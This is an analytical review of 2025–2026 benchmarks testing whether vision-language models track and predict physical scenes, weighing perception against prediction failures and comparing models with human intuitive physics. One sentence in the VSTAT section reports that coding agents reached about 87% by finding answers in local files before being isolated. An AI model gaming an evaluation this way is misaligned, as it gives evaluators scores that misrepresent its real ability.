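A model's rank can vary even within one benchmark. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (November 2026), which tests how well models combine several views of a scene, Claude Fable 5 came third at reconstructing the layout but seventh overall. GPT-6 Astra led at every level of the test and scored 59.5 overall, against 48.4 for the runner-up, Qwen3.8-Max.

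### How fast the gaps move

The best evidence of how fast models are improving comes from subtask 4 of EgoExo-Next, which tested several generations of models under the same rules. People outscored OpenAI's GPT-5.2 by 65 points and GPT-6, released less than a year later, by 37. GPT-5.2 closed about a tenth of the gap between guessing and human accuracy, and GPT-6 closed about half.

The same jump widened the gap between proprietary and open-weight models. GPT-5.2 was 2 points ahead of the best open-weight model on this subtask, and GPT-6 is 30 points ahead. But the best open-weight models that Li and colleagues tested, the Qwen3-VL family, date from 2025, so some of the 30 points reflect the year between the models rather than a lasting difference between the two classes. Testing an open-weight model from autumn 2026 on the same questions would show how much.

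Models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. R&D World reports that when the benchmark came out, every frontier model scored below 1%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9%. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. The games are abstract, and the player sees the result of each action before choosing the next, so the score doesn't carry over to open-loop prediction of real scenes. It does show that models can close a gap of almost the full scale within a few generations.

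Image generators have improved at different rates. On WorldCast, ByteDance's score rose from 16.0 with Seedream 4.5 to 33.6 with Seedream 5.0 Pro, while OpenAI's rose from 66.2 with GPT-Image-2 to 72.8 with GPT-Image-2.5.

Open-weight models can also improve quickly when trained for the task. Liu and colleagues trained three small ones, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, on 420,000 questions about simulated rooms. On new simulated rooms, all three scored between 76% and 77%, well above both people and GPT-6 Astra. On real scenes, which were not part of the training, the best model rose from 42.7% to 67.7%, closing more than half of its gap with GPT-6 Astra and leaving it about 10 points behind people. The gap between proprietary and open-weight models on FlowBench may therefore come more from what the models were trained on than from a limit on what small open-weight models can learn.

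### What else differs when two models take the same test

A model's benchmark score also depends on its settings, the images it receives and the software around it. Changing one of these can affect the score as much as switching to a different model.

| What changed | Model and test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra, spatial puzzles in Visual Cipher Bench | 20% | 80% |
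| Lowest to highest reasoning setting | GPT-6 Astra, real scenes in FlowBench | 88.4% | 89.9% |
| Ten camera frames at each step instead of one | Gemma-4-31B, reaching the object in HumanCLAW | 27% | 13% |
| No check on each movement before the body makes it | Gemma-4-31B, reaching the object in HumanCLAW | 27% | 2% |
| All pictures in one grid instead of one after another | GPT-Image-2.5, WorldCast | 72.8 | 50.1 |
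| Programming tools and a chance to inspect and redo pictures | GPT-Image-2.5, WorldCast | 72.8 | 82.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra as the language model that guides the drawing | Nano Banana Pro, WorldCast | 42.8 | 61.2 |

Thinking budget, the amount of reasoning a model may do before it answers, matters most when a problem takes many steps. Raising it quadrupled GPT-6 Astra's score on the spatial puzzles but added less than two points on FlowBench, where each question involves one movement. A larger budget doesn't always help. Claude Opus 5.5 got 70% of the spatial puzzles right at its second-highest setting and 57% at its highest. EgoExo-Next capped some models' answers, including GPT-6's, at 32 tokens. If the cap also applied to hidden reasoning, these models had almost no room to reason and could probably score higher with a larger cap.

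The effect of a model's size is hard to separate from the effect of its being proprietary or open-weight, because researchers tend to compare the largest proprietary models with open-weight models small enough to run on their own machines. None of the open-weight models in the FlowBench comparison has more than 32 billion parameters. Li and colleagues ran most of their open-weight models on eight consumer graphics cards. The one very large open-weight model they tested, Qwen3-VL-235B, scored 40.9%, while the 8-billion-parameter version, about a thirtieth of the size, scored 36.3%. Size alone may not explain much of the gap between proprietary and open-weight models, but a fair test would include the largest open-weight models of the same year.

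The effect of extra video frames depends on the task. The three earlier frames in EgoExo-Next add five points to the models' average because they show which way the action is going. In HumanCLAW, the current view matters most, and giving Gemma ten frames per step halved its success at reaching the object. Giving every model the same number of frames can therefore favour whichever model performs best with that number.

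Image resolution can have a similar effect. Services often shrink large images before the model processes them, and the amount varies between services. When a test's options are neighbouring moments of one action, the detail that distinguishes them, such as a finger touching a handle, may be only a few pixels wide. A model can then fail because shrinking the image removed that detail.

Scores can depend on the tools and software around a model as well as on the model itself. With the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, according to a statement by ARC Prize quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The 99.9% came with an OpenAI adapter that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. Without the adapter, the model has to work out again what it had already learned about the game. The higher figure is the better measure of what a complete system can do. Comparing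 models requires equivalent software for each, which is hard to arrange when a developer builds an adapter only for its own model.

High costs and long running times limit which of these comparisons researchers can make. The ARC-AGI-3 run with the adapter cost $19,000, and a single WorldCast run with the programming tools could take more than an hour. To save money, Liu and colleagues gave the proprietary models only 20% to 50% of the FlowBench questions, and different models got different samples. On the real scenes, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points when the model answered half of the questions and about 4 when it answered a fifth. The one-point difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is therefore too small to show which is better, while the lead of almost 40 points over the best untrained open-weight model is far too large to come from sampling.

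## Seeing, tracking or predicting: which part fails

A wrong answer on a multi-step test can come from a failure to see, track or predict. Suppose someone puts a cup behind a kettle and then takes the kettle away, and a model answers that the counter is now empty. The model may never have recognised the cup, may have lost track of it once the kettle hid it, or may have failed to predict that removing the kettle would uncover it. All three failures produce the same answer, and ENACT's breakdown of GPT-5's errors can't distinguish them.

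Researchers separate these causes by taking over part of the model's work and checking whether its score recovers. They can replace the images with a written description, so the model no longer has to read images, or supply the true state of the scene from a simulator, which also leaves it little to track. They can also set a task in which nothing changes, so the model has nothing to predict. If the score recovers, the part they took over was lowering it, but if the score stays low, something else is wrong too.

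### VSTAT: every event is on screen

VSTAT, Yu and colleagues' June 2026 benchmark of visual state tracking, tests seeing and tracking but hardly any prediction. Of its 834 clips, 450 were made in the 3D graphics program Blender, 304 come from YouTube, and the team recorded the other 80. Most last less than 30 seconds. The 1,500 questions ask, for example, which word someone typed, where a tile in a sliding puzzle ended up, or how many shots each basketball player took. The wrong options are answers that a typical tracking mistake would produce.

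Numerical answers earn partial credit, so the scores below, out of 100, are not simply percentages of correct answers. For example, if someone turns eight pages and the model answers seven, it gets 0.8 of a point. The second column gives results with reasoning switched on or set to a higher level.

| | Less or no reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.5 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 43.9 |
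| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 39.8 | 38.8 |
| Always giving the most frequent answer | 37.8 | – |
| LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B (best open-weight) | 35.1 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 33.2 | 28.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 30.6 | 30.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only about an eighth of the way from the most-frequent-answer baseline to the human score. Every open-weight model scored below that baseline, but the baseline has an advantage over test-takers because it uses the answer key to find the best fixed answer for each kind of question. The open-weight models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters, and Google's were the only proprietary models evaluated on the full test.

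Yu and colleagues tried three remedies, one of which was to slow the video down. Gemini samples one frame per second, but an event in the simulated clips can last only a fifth of a second, so the model could miss it. The team repeated every frame of some five-second clips five times, which made each event last at least a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose only from 51.4 to 53.6.

More reasoning didn't help either, as the table shows. In one clip of a barista, Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly counted four cups of espresso at its low reasoning setting. At its high setting it answered six, because it counted some cups again after the camera cut to a wider shot.

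The third remedy was to let agents write code to analyse the video or choose which parts of it to inspect. The trial used 39 questions, on which the most-frequent-answer baseline scores 50.8. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 scored 53.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own 52.6, the same model inside a video agent 43.6, and Claude Code with Opus 4.7 37.6. With so few questions, the margin of error is around 15 points, which is too large to rank the agents reliably, but all four scores were far below people's score on the full benchmark. Before the team isolated them from the rest of the computer, coding agents had scored about 87% by finding the answers in local files.

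### What changes when the model reads a transcript

For three of the simulated tasks (a rolling die, a cup game and a ball in a tilting box), Yu and colleagues wrote out by hand what each clip shows. The strongest models answered almost perfectly from these descriptions. They did much worse from the video, even on five-second clips, and no better than guessing on clips longer than ten seconds.

One of the die questions is how many separate times the pink face lands on the floor during 19 rolls, counting the starting position. The transcript lists the direction of each roll and the three visible faces at the start and after each roll. The first roll brings pink from underneath to the front. From this, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out that pink is opposite red, so pink is on the floor whenever red is on top. It then went down the list and got the correct count, four.

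Yu and colleagues conclude that models track correctly in text and fail at seeing. For these three tasks, the contrast between text and video is strong evidence that the video is the obstacle, but weaker evidence that the models are good at tracking. The die question requires some geometry, but the transcript gives the visible faces after every roll, so the model doesn't have to keep track of the die's position itself. Whoever writes the transcript also decides where one event ends and the next begins, which a model watching the video has to do on its own. The lists are also short, so they provide little evidence about tracking a long series of events.

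Most VSTAT clips are too complicated to transcribe. To cover a wider range of tasks, the team compared Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning with the video on 70 questions and sorted the failures into three types.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event recognition | The model misreads what happened | The centre and right cups change places, but the model reports a swap of the left and right cups |
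| Entity association | It fails to connect a person or object with earlier appearances | It gives the same volleyball player a new shirt number at each touch of the ball |
| State update | It reads the event correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it | It reports the swap of the centre and right cups, but leaves the target cup in the centre |

More than half of the failures were errors in event recognition, and most of the others were errors in entity association. Errors in updating the state were relatively rare. The team acknowledges that the method is weak because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it processed the images.

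### Supplying the true state

A simulator can provide the facts of a scene, so nobody has to transcribe them. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to study models that judge whether a robot or software agent has completed its task. Most of the episodes come from MiniGrid, a simple grid world where an agent picks up keys, opens doors and walks to a goal.

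In the true-state experiment, published in November 2026, the judge was given a successful episode and had to identify the type of task and the exact objective, then decide whether a second episode met the same objective. The team ran the experiment with images, with selected facts from the simulator, and with both. The facts left out the objective and anything that would reveal whether the episode succeeded. The last column gives the share of cases in which the judge got all three parts right.

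| Model | Evidence | Type of task | Objective | Success or failure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Images | 44% | 41% | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | True state | 91% | 91% | 90% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 | Both | 85% | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Images | 70% | 40% | 76% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | True state | 95% | 91% | 97% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Both | 98% | 93% | ~100% | 93% |

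GPT-5.4 rose from 32% to 82% mainly because it better understood what the agent was supposed to do. Its accuracy at judging whether the agent succeeded rose much less, from 73% to 90%. A stricter measure uses pairs of episodes with the same actions, where one succeeds and the other fails because of a small change to the scene, such as a moved goal. The judge has to get both right, so always answering "success" scores zero. On this measure, GPT-5.4 scored 47% with images and 77% with the true state, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 60% and 93%.

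The 98 groups of episodes come from only nine environments. When the team allowed for differences between environments, the confidence interval for GPT-5.4's gain included zero, so the gain may not carry over to other settings.

Judging an episode also requires less than predicting one. The judge sees the scenes that followed the actions and decides whether they meet the objective, so it doesn't need to know in advance what turning a key or stepping forward will do. The experiment therefore shows that many wrong verdicts come from misread images and the misunderstood objectives that result, but not that the same models could have predicted the later scenes from the true state of the first one. Zhang and colleagues state that they aren't trying to establish whether a VLM has an internal world model.

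### A large gap with nothing to predict

On EgoExo-Next, models struggled to match the views from two cameras even when they had nothing to predict. This suggests that prediction is not their main difficulty. If it were, the gap between people and models should shrink on tasks that require no prediction.

ActiveVision, a benchmark from July 2026, uses only still images, so its tasks involve no events. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes its 17 kinds of task, with five examples of each. In one, the test-taker follows a rope through a tangle and lists the labels along it. Others involve counting separate patches of grassland in an aerial photograph or finding the fabric shapes that match a template. A program draws each puzzle, so the team knows the exact answer, and an image generator then makes the drawing look like a photograph.

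Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per question. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, got 9 of the 85 questions right (10.6%), and it got none right in 11 of the 17 kinds of task. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 8.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the highest setting improved its accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%, at almost a hundred times the cost. Without the image, it also scored 2.4%.

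On three path-tracing tasks, the models list what they meet along a path of at least six steps. Most had gone wrong within the first step or two, and none completed a path. An answer must match exactly, so a long list with one wrong label earns nothing, but this strict marking isn't the main reason for the low scores. On a multi-step test, such early failures could be mistaken for an inability to follow long sequences.

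Programming tools helped more here than on VSTAT. Claude Code with Fable 5 solved 50.6% of the questions, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 37.6%. The gains were largest where code could measure and match shapes, and smallest where it had to follow a line. The agents tended to miss their own programs' errors. In one maze, the code mistook a shadowed hedge for a corridor, and the agent accepted the resulting path even though an image it had just made showed the mistake.

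These tasks don't require prediction, but they still require tracking, because someone following a rope has to remember which strand they are on. Zhang and colleagues also chose images that are hard to summarise in words, so the 10.6% result is weak evidence of how well models see in general. GPT-6 Astra, which they didn't test, matches people on existing benchmarks of two-dimensional spatial reasoning. ActiveVision still shows that an 85-point gap can arise without any physical prediction.

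Studies with a wider mix of questions also trace many errors to perception. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues tested models on questions that people find easy and attributed 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions on everyday visual skills, also reports consistent weaknesses in current models.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) divides the errors more finely, sorting 8,573 failures by 24 models on 522 tasks. About 53% were errors about things visible in the image, 41% were errors about things the image doesn't show, such as earlier events or quantities hidden behind obstacles, and only 5% were errors of logic. To infer what the image doesn't show, a system needs a representation of the state as well as accurate perception. Percentages like these also depend on the questions, since a benchmark made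 up mostly of hard images will produce mostly perceptual errors.

### Evidence that prediction fails too

Most of the evidence that prediction fails separately is older. In June 2025, Gao and colleagues published WM-ABench, which tests perception and prediction separately in six simulators. Perception questions cover things like which of two objects is larger or which way something is moving. Prediction questions cover what the scene will look like after an object falls, a robot pushes something or a car turns. The team made the wrong options by simulating a different action or starting state, so all the options look alike.

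The strongest models of the time had caught up with people on some perception questions. They scored between 92% and 100% on comparing sizes, while people scored 93%. They were still worse than people at prediction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 predicted the outcome of a driving action correctly 81% to 85% of the time, compared with 98% for people. On navigation over several steps, the best of the earlier models scored 43.8% and people scored 90.0%.

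Gao and colleagues then tested whether the models made wrong predictions because they had misread the scenes. They kept only the scenes for which all the models had answered every relevant perception question correctly. If misreading were the main problem, accuracy should have risen sharply. For example, a model that guesses on the 30% of scenes it misreads and gets 85% of the others right would score 67% overall and 85% after the filter. For four models, including GPT-4o, the change in accuracy on collisions ranged from −1.1 to +0.4 points. Accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.0 points for sliding objects and 1.5 to 3.6 points for falling ones. The team concludes that the models lack the physical knowledge to simulate how objects interact.

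This is the most direct evidence of a prediction deficit, but the filter is imperfect. It removes a scene if any model misread it, so each model also loses scenes it read correctly, which makes the change look smaller. The perception questions also may not cover the detail that distinguishes the right outcome from three near copies. A model can correctly identify an object's colour, size and starting position and still fail to detect which of four similar images shows it slightly further left.

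The same difficulty affects another of the team's findings. In one robot simulator, the open-weight model Qwen2-VL predicted 95.3% of drops and 91.4% of lifts correctly, but did little better than chance on pushes. The scenes look alike, which suggests that the model had learned what lifting does but not what pushing does, though the results of two pushes may also be harder to tell apart than the results of two lifts.

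*WorldPrediction* (Chen, Chung and colleagues, June 2025) tested longer activities, such as cooking and furniture assembly. The test-taker sees a picture from before and one from after, then chooses either which of four video clips shows the action that made the difference or the right order for a series of three to ten actions. Both are inverse tasks. The clips show the same kind of action in a different place or from a different angle, so matching the background doesn't help.

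The best model got 57.0% of the single actions right, and the best system overall got 38.1% of the orderings right, where guessing gives 25%. People's score is perfect because the team kept only the questions that both annotators had answered correctly. This cut the first part from 1,500 draft questions to 825 and the second from 1,500 to 570. As on EgoExo-Next, such filtering tends to widen the gap between people and models.

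Chen and colleagues observe that the best systems rely largely on text descriptions, whereas people can work from what they see. The 38.1% came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was given captions written by a VLM instead of the videos. The best VLM given the videos themselves scored only slightly lower, at 36.7%. Text helped less here than on VSTAT, but the two experiments aren't equivalent. VSTAT's transcripts were accurate, while these captions could contain the VLM's mistakes.

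Better captions did make a large difference to some small programs that the team had trained to plan sequences of actions. The programs ordered fewer than half of the sequences correctly from the videos, but up to 70.6% from captions written by people. Misreading the videos therefore caused many of their errors, but even the best result with human captions left nearly 30% of the sequences wrong.

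Later results are mixed. The study of VLM judges also includes a one-step prediction task in MiniGrid, in which the model sees the current view and an action, then picks the next view from four images. Ten models scored between 17.5% and 28.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Giving them the wrong action, or none, changed their scores by at most 7 points in either direction, so they seem to have made little use of the action. But they may also have misread the images. When asked to describe a single view, GPT-5.4 placed the agent correctly 90% of the time, but its list of objects overlapped only 23% with the true one on average. The true-state experiment didn't cover this task, so it can't show which part failed here.

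The strongest recent models do much better on another one-step test, FlowBench, where GPT-6 Astra outscored people on real scenes. So the single-step failures of 2025 models are a poor guide to the best models now. But on Grid-Bench, a many-step test with no images to misread, models still fail more often as the number of events grows.

### How far a perception failure excuses the world model

If a model answers correctly from an accurate description of a scene but wrongly from an image of it, the problem is in reading the image. Its score on the images then underestimates how well it can reason about changes in such scenes. Gemini 3.1 Pro could work out the hidden face of a die from a list of visible ones, so its failure on the video can't be due to an inability to reason about how dice roll. Errors in perception are a good explanation for failures on the three VSTAT tasks with transcripts.

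Misreading a picture only partly excuses a model's wrong prediction, because a world model has to represent the surroundings as well as predict how they change. A system that forms the wrong state from a picture has failed at representing them, even if it would predict perfectly from the right state. The difference matters to a researcher deciding what to fix, but it matters less to a robot's owner, because either failure can lead the robot to knock over a glass.

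In video, seeing is also hard to separate from tracking and predicting. To recognise that two cups have swapped places, a model has to infer an action from the scene before and after, which is a small inverse task. Yu and colleagues count a mistake here as a failure of perception. They do the same when a model gives a volleyball player a new number at each touch, though knowing that players keep their numbers is knowledge about the world. People probably use such knowledge to make sense of blurred or half-hidden objects. A model with a poor grasp of how things persist and move may therefore see less well too, and a weak world model may cause some of the errors that researchers label as perception.

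This objection doesn't apply to ActiveVision, because its images are still. The models' poor results there are evidence of a visual weakness separate from any trouble with physical change. How much of the gap on a prediction benchmark comes from that weakness will vary with the images, and researchers have to measure both problems on the same questions.

ENACT would suit such an experiment, because researchers could replace each image with its scene graph and leave the questions unchanged. If GPT-5 then put nearly all the ten-scene sequences in order, errors in reading images would explain most of its drop in accuracy on long sequences. If its accuracy still fell with length, poor vision couldn't be the whole explanation. Neither result would reveal much about prediction, since ENACT's action descriptions already include the results. To test prediction as well, researchers would have to describe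 only what the robot does, for example that it pulls the fridge's handle, and have the model work out what follows.

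## Whether failure on long sequences shows that a model has no world model

The claim that current AI models have no world model rests on an argument like this:

1. A system that keeps an accurate model of a scene would do well on long sequences.
2. People do well on them, and do so by using such a model.
3. Current AI models do badly.
4. So current AI models lack a model of the scene.

The argument is strongest when it compares short and long questions on the same test. In ENACT, the instructions, image style and answer format are the same for three images as for ten. A clumsy answer format or an odd camera angle should lower GPT-5's score at both lengths, yet GPT-5 comes fairly close to people at three images and falls far behind at ten. The natural explanation is that GPT-5 doesn't maintain a record of the scene across the longer sequence, but compounding errors and fewer lucky guesses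 are enough to produce roughly the same decline.

Also, if accurate models lead to success and current systems fail, it follows only that these systems lack an accurate model of the scene, not that they have no model at all. Because errors compound, a system that represents the scene well enough to get nine out of ten single steps right can still fail most long sequences. On ENACT's ten-image forward questions, GPT-5 gets nearly half of the steps right. It may get some of them right by matching images to phrases without following the scene, but a system that represented nothing would score much lower.

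Benchmark papers usually claim less than the fourth statement. Chen and colleagues write that humans "are known to have an internal 'world model'", but about AI they say only that it is "not clear" how current models can learn one. Gao and colleagues report "striking limitations in basic world modeling abilities". For example, almost all the models they tested performed close to chance at distinguishing paths of motion, and models tended to judge blue objects to be faster than green ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs are "still far from robust embodied world models". These are all claims about the quality of world models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus comes closer to the full conclusion in a 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, though his title also includes the qualifier "robust".

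Oh takes the opposite view and calls language models and VLMs "canonical examples of implicit world models", because the text they learn from reflects how events unfold. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Oh describes general knowledge of how the world works, while Wang and colleagues describe success at tracking one particular kitchen through a series of changes.

### How a test can hide an ability

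Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows, from performance, what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines tend to neglect this distinction. English speakers fail to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because they run out of working memory, even though they know the grammar. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported than at one in which it rests on a surface. A test that required good control of the hands would not have revealed this knowledge.

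In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (autumn 2026), Cai, Wu, Tao and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra control a robot in 100 household activities in BEHAVIOR, the simulator behind ENACT. The model completed 1% of the activities when it had to specify the angle of each arm joint, and 37% when it specified where the robot's hands should go and ordinary control software worked out the joint angles. Its knowledge of kitchens was the same in both cases, so the first version mostly measured whether it could turn an intention into joint angles.

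If researchers could blame every failure on the test, no result would count against a model. Firestone avoids this problem by asking whether the failure persists once the suspected obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but that might only be because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, which is much better evidence that he lacked the ability than his failure to speak.

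Firestone describes a similar result for image-recognition networks. Nine of them stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned to tell whether two objects were touching. Neither blurred vision nor a lack of suitable labels explained the failure, so Firestone accepts it as a real gap in those networks. His article is about whether such networks see as people do, but his method of ruling out other explanations for a failure also applies to world models.

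The known obstacles in multi-step tests include hard-to-read images and strict limits on answer length. With accurate transcripts, the strongest models were almost perfect at three VSTAT tasks, so their failures on the videos are weak evidence about their ability to track events. On Grid-Bench, models have no images to misread and plenty of room to reason, but their accuracy still falls as the number of events grows, so these obstacles don't explain all of the difficulty.

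Failure on ordinary tasks doesn't settle whether a system has a world model. But a world model that the system can't use in those tasks is arguably worth little, which is a good reason to judge a product by its performance under realistic conditions.

A stronger version of the reply is that a world model has to hold the current state as well as rules. Memory is separate from grammar, because the rules of English would be the same for someone with twice the working memory. But a system may have the rule that cups stay where people put them, and if it loses track of a particular cup, it has still failed at part of what a world model has to do. Long sequences test that part. Even so, a system that loses the cup after forty events had a record of it until then, and a written record counts too if the system keeps it up to date and uses it.

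Engineers don't require a world model to stay perfectly accurate over long sequences either. *World Models* (2026), a survey, uses the term for language models that predict the next state of a scene as a written description, even though their accuracy drops substantially as the predicted sequence gets longer.

### Whether people succeed by simulating the scene

Psychologists have good evidence that people can predict some physical events by simulating them in their heads. In *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed that the mind contains an "intuitive physics engine", similar to the software that moves objects in video games but rougher. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, according to the theory, people estimate where the blocks are, simulate their motion under approximate physical laws, and repeat this a few times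 with slightly different positions. Their answer depends on how often the simulated tower falls.

A few runs give only a rough answer. If the tower would fall in 70% of all possible runs, an estimate from five of them has a standard error of about 20 percentage points (√(0.7 × 0.3 / 5)). The theory therefore predicts unsteady judgments as well as good ones. Battaglia and colleagues' model fitted people's answers in five tasks, including answers that showed several illusions and biases. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* applies the same idea to liquids, treating them as collections of particles.

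Other results fit the simulation account less well. Someone who judges likelihood by counting outcomes in imagined runs should never rate "the ball hits the box and the box falls over" as more likely than "the ball hits the box", because every run with both events includes the first. Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues reported in 2020 that people make this kind of mistake about physical scenes. In *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), they described three more experiments whose results conflict with assumptions they think any simulation theory must make.

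Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argue that simulation can explain only part of physical reasoning. People often reach the right conclusion even when they know too little to run a simulation. For example, someone needs only a rule about closed containers to conclude that water in a sealed bottle will stay inside during a bumpy car ride, without knowing the shape of the bottle or the bumps in the road.

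People also make systematic errors in lifelike situations. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review, reports that people overestimate how much an object's mass affects the speed of its fall, even with real objects they can pick up. They also misunderstand reflections when standing in front of a real mirror. But a person could make such errors while simulating with a wrong law of motion, so the errors alone don't refute the simulation theory. The format of the test matters here too. *Rolling Motion Along an Incline* notes that people misjudge sparse displays of moving objects, yet time their muscles accurately to catch balls of different mass that fall from different heights.

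The dispute is still open. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* identifies the central issue: whether the brain keeps updating an object's state over short intervals. The alternative is that the brain relies on a learned link from what a person sees to what they do. Such a link is quick and good enough for many purposes but doesn't adapt well to new situations.

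The simulations in this debate cover a few seconds of falling, rolling or pouring, so they are weak evidence about how someone follows nine events in a kitchen. A person sorting ENACT's images could rely on rules (diced pineapple doesn't become whole again) and landmarks (the fridge is open from this image on), and imagine the movement only where two images are hard to tell apart. People would then need to keep track of what has changed, but not to simulate the room continuously.

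Whether failure on long sequences shows that an AI system has no world model depends on what counts as a world model. If it has to be a running simulation, nobody has shown that people's success on long sequences depends on one. If any record of the scene with rules for updating it counts, people surely use one. But by that standard, an AI system with patchy rules and a short-lived record also has a world model, though a worse one than people have.

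### What changes when the model can look again

The poor results on long sequences come mainly from tests in which the model answers without seeing the result of each choice. A robot controller, by contrast, usually works in closed loop. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a typical set-up. GPT-6 Astra receives camera images, joint readings, the instruction and a history of its actions. It chooses targets for the robot's two hands, the robot carries out one to five small control steps, and the model sees the new state before choosing again.

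Looking again after each movement removes most of the need for long predictions because errors have no time to build up. Suppose each movement leaves a gripper 5 millimetres from its predicted position. After 40 movements without looking, the gripper could be 20 centimetres off if the errors all point the same way, or about 3 centimetres off if they point in random directions (5 × √40 millimetres). If the model gets a new view of the gripper after every movement, it only has to deal with the latest 5 millimetres.

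Looking again also makes it possible to retry. If each of n steps succeeds with probability q, and the model can notice a failure and make up to r attempts at each step, its chance of finishing is

(1 − (1 − q)^r)^n

If each attempt at a step succeeds with probability q = 0.9, the robot's chance of completing all 20 steps is 12% with one attempt per step, 82% with up to two and 98% with up to three. The system's knowledge is the same in all three cases. These figures assume that failures are visible, that the robot can undo them and that attempts are independent.

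Cai and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on SIMPLE, a set of tasks in which a simulated humanoid robot picks up objects or hands them over. The model succeeded in 85 of 120 trials without any examples. It succeeded in 109 when it first studied about 100 recorded demonstrations of each task and wrote itself notes and small programs, with no change to its trained parameters. A specialised controller trained on demonstrations had succeeded in 108.

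These are impressive results for a general-purpose model, but the trials are short. A step in SIMPLE lasts a fiftieth of a second. In the trials that the model solved both with and without examples, it averaged 377 steps without them, or less than eight seconds of movement. The number of events to follow is closer to that of a short ENACT question than a long one.

The team also gave the model up to ten times the usual number of steps. The model could use material it had prepared from training examples, except on SIMPLE.

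| Test | What the robot has to do | Success with the usual limit | Success with up to ten times as many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLE (80 trials, no examples) | Pick up objects with a humanoid body | 81% | 99% |
| RoboDojo (210 trials) | Handle objects on a table | 28% | 82% |
| Bench2Dex (78 trials) | Handle objects with many-fingered hands | 26% | 62% |
| LHPR-VLN (114 trials) | Find two to four places in a building in the right order | 21% | 29% |

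Extra steps help least in the navigation test, where the model can't take back a mistake. When it announces that it has reached a place, the test moves on to the next one whether or not the model is right. With the higher limit, GPT-6 Astra found 63% of the individual places. If its successes were independent, it would find all three places in a run 25% of the time (0.63³). It did so 29% of the time, which is close to that figure, so errors compound again when the model can't correct them.

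Direct evidence on how often the model should get a new observation is weaker. In a separate RoboDojo experiment, success fell from 15.6% to 11.4% when the model had to plan four movements at a time instead of one. With 126 trials in each condition, a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. Success was 20.0% when the model could choose between one and four movements, so it may be able to detect when it can safely continue without a new observation.

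Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, compared GPT-6 Astra with three other frontier models. Before each action, the model predicts what it will see next, then compares the prediction with the next observation, so each prediction covers only one action. The models scored 86 to 99 out of 100 for following instructions and 69 to 83 for spatial reasoning, but only 39 to 47 for handling objects, where specialised controllers scored 63 to 66. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the handling failures to a poor understanding of how to grasp objects. All four models scored zero at stacking bowls, mainly because they kept failing to grip the rim until they ran out of steps. A new observation after each attempt doesn't help much if the model keeps misjudging what the next grip will do.

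Simulators also usually pause while the model computes. On RoboDojo, the usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of movement, while GPT-6 Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing. Cai and colleagues therefore built a simulated apartment where time keeps running. In one episode, the model correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 seconds after that and the egg charred. When the scene keeps changing, a slow controller has to predict how it will look when a decision takes effect.

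Current models do badly on many tests of long prediction without feedback, but they don't always do badly at acting over many steps. GPT-6 Astra's success with feedback doesn't prove that it has a rich world model, since a system could in principle learn which movement suits which image without predicting anything. But it does show that a model that fails to predict ten steps ahead can still do a lot competently.

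### Applying the same standard to people

People also fail at prediction tasks, but we don't conclude that they have no world model. Computers beat the best human players at chess, partly because they look further ahead, yet nobody infers that a losing grandmaster has no model of the board. Hardly anyone could apply 64 events to a grid of 250 cells in their head, and we would blame memory. On FlowBench's real scenes, GPT-6 Astra outscored people, who often answered as if nothing had moved. Many researchers would call this a failure to update the state if a VLM did it, but would attribute it to inattention or an unnatural question in people.

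*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of scoring animals or machines against an inflated idea of what people can do. The remedy is to examine the human side of a comparison as critically as the machine side.

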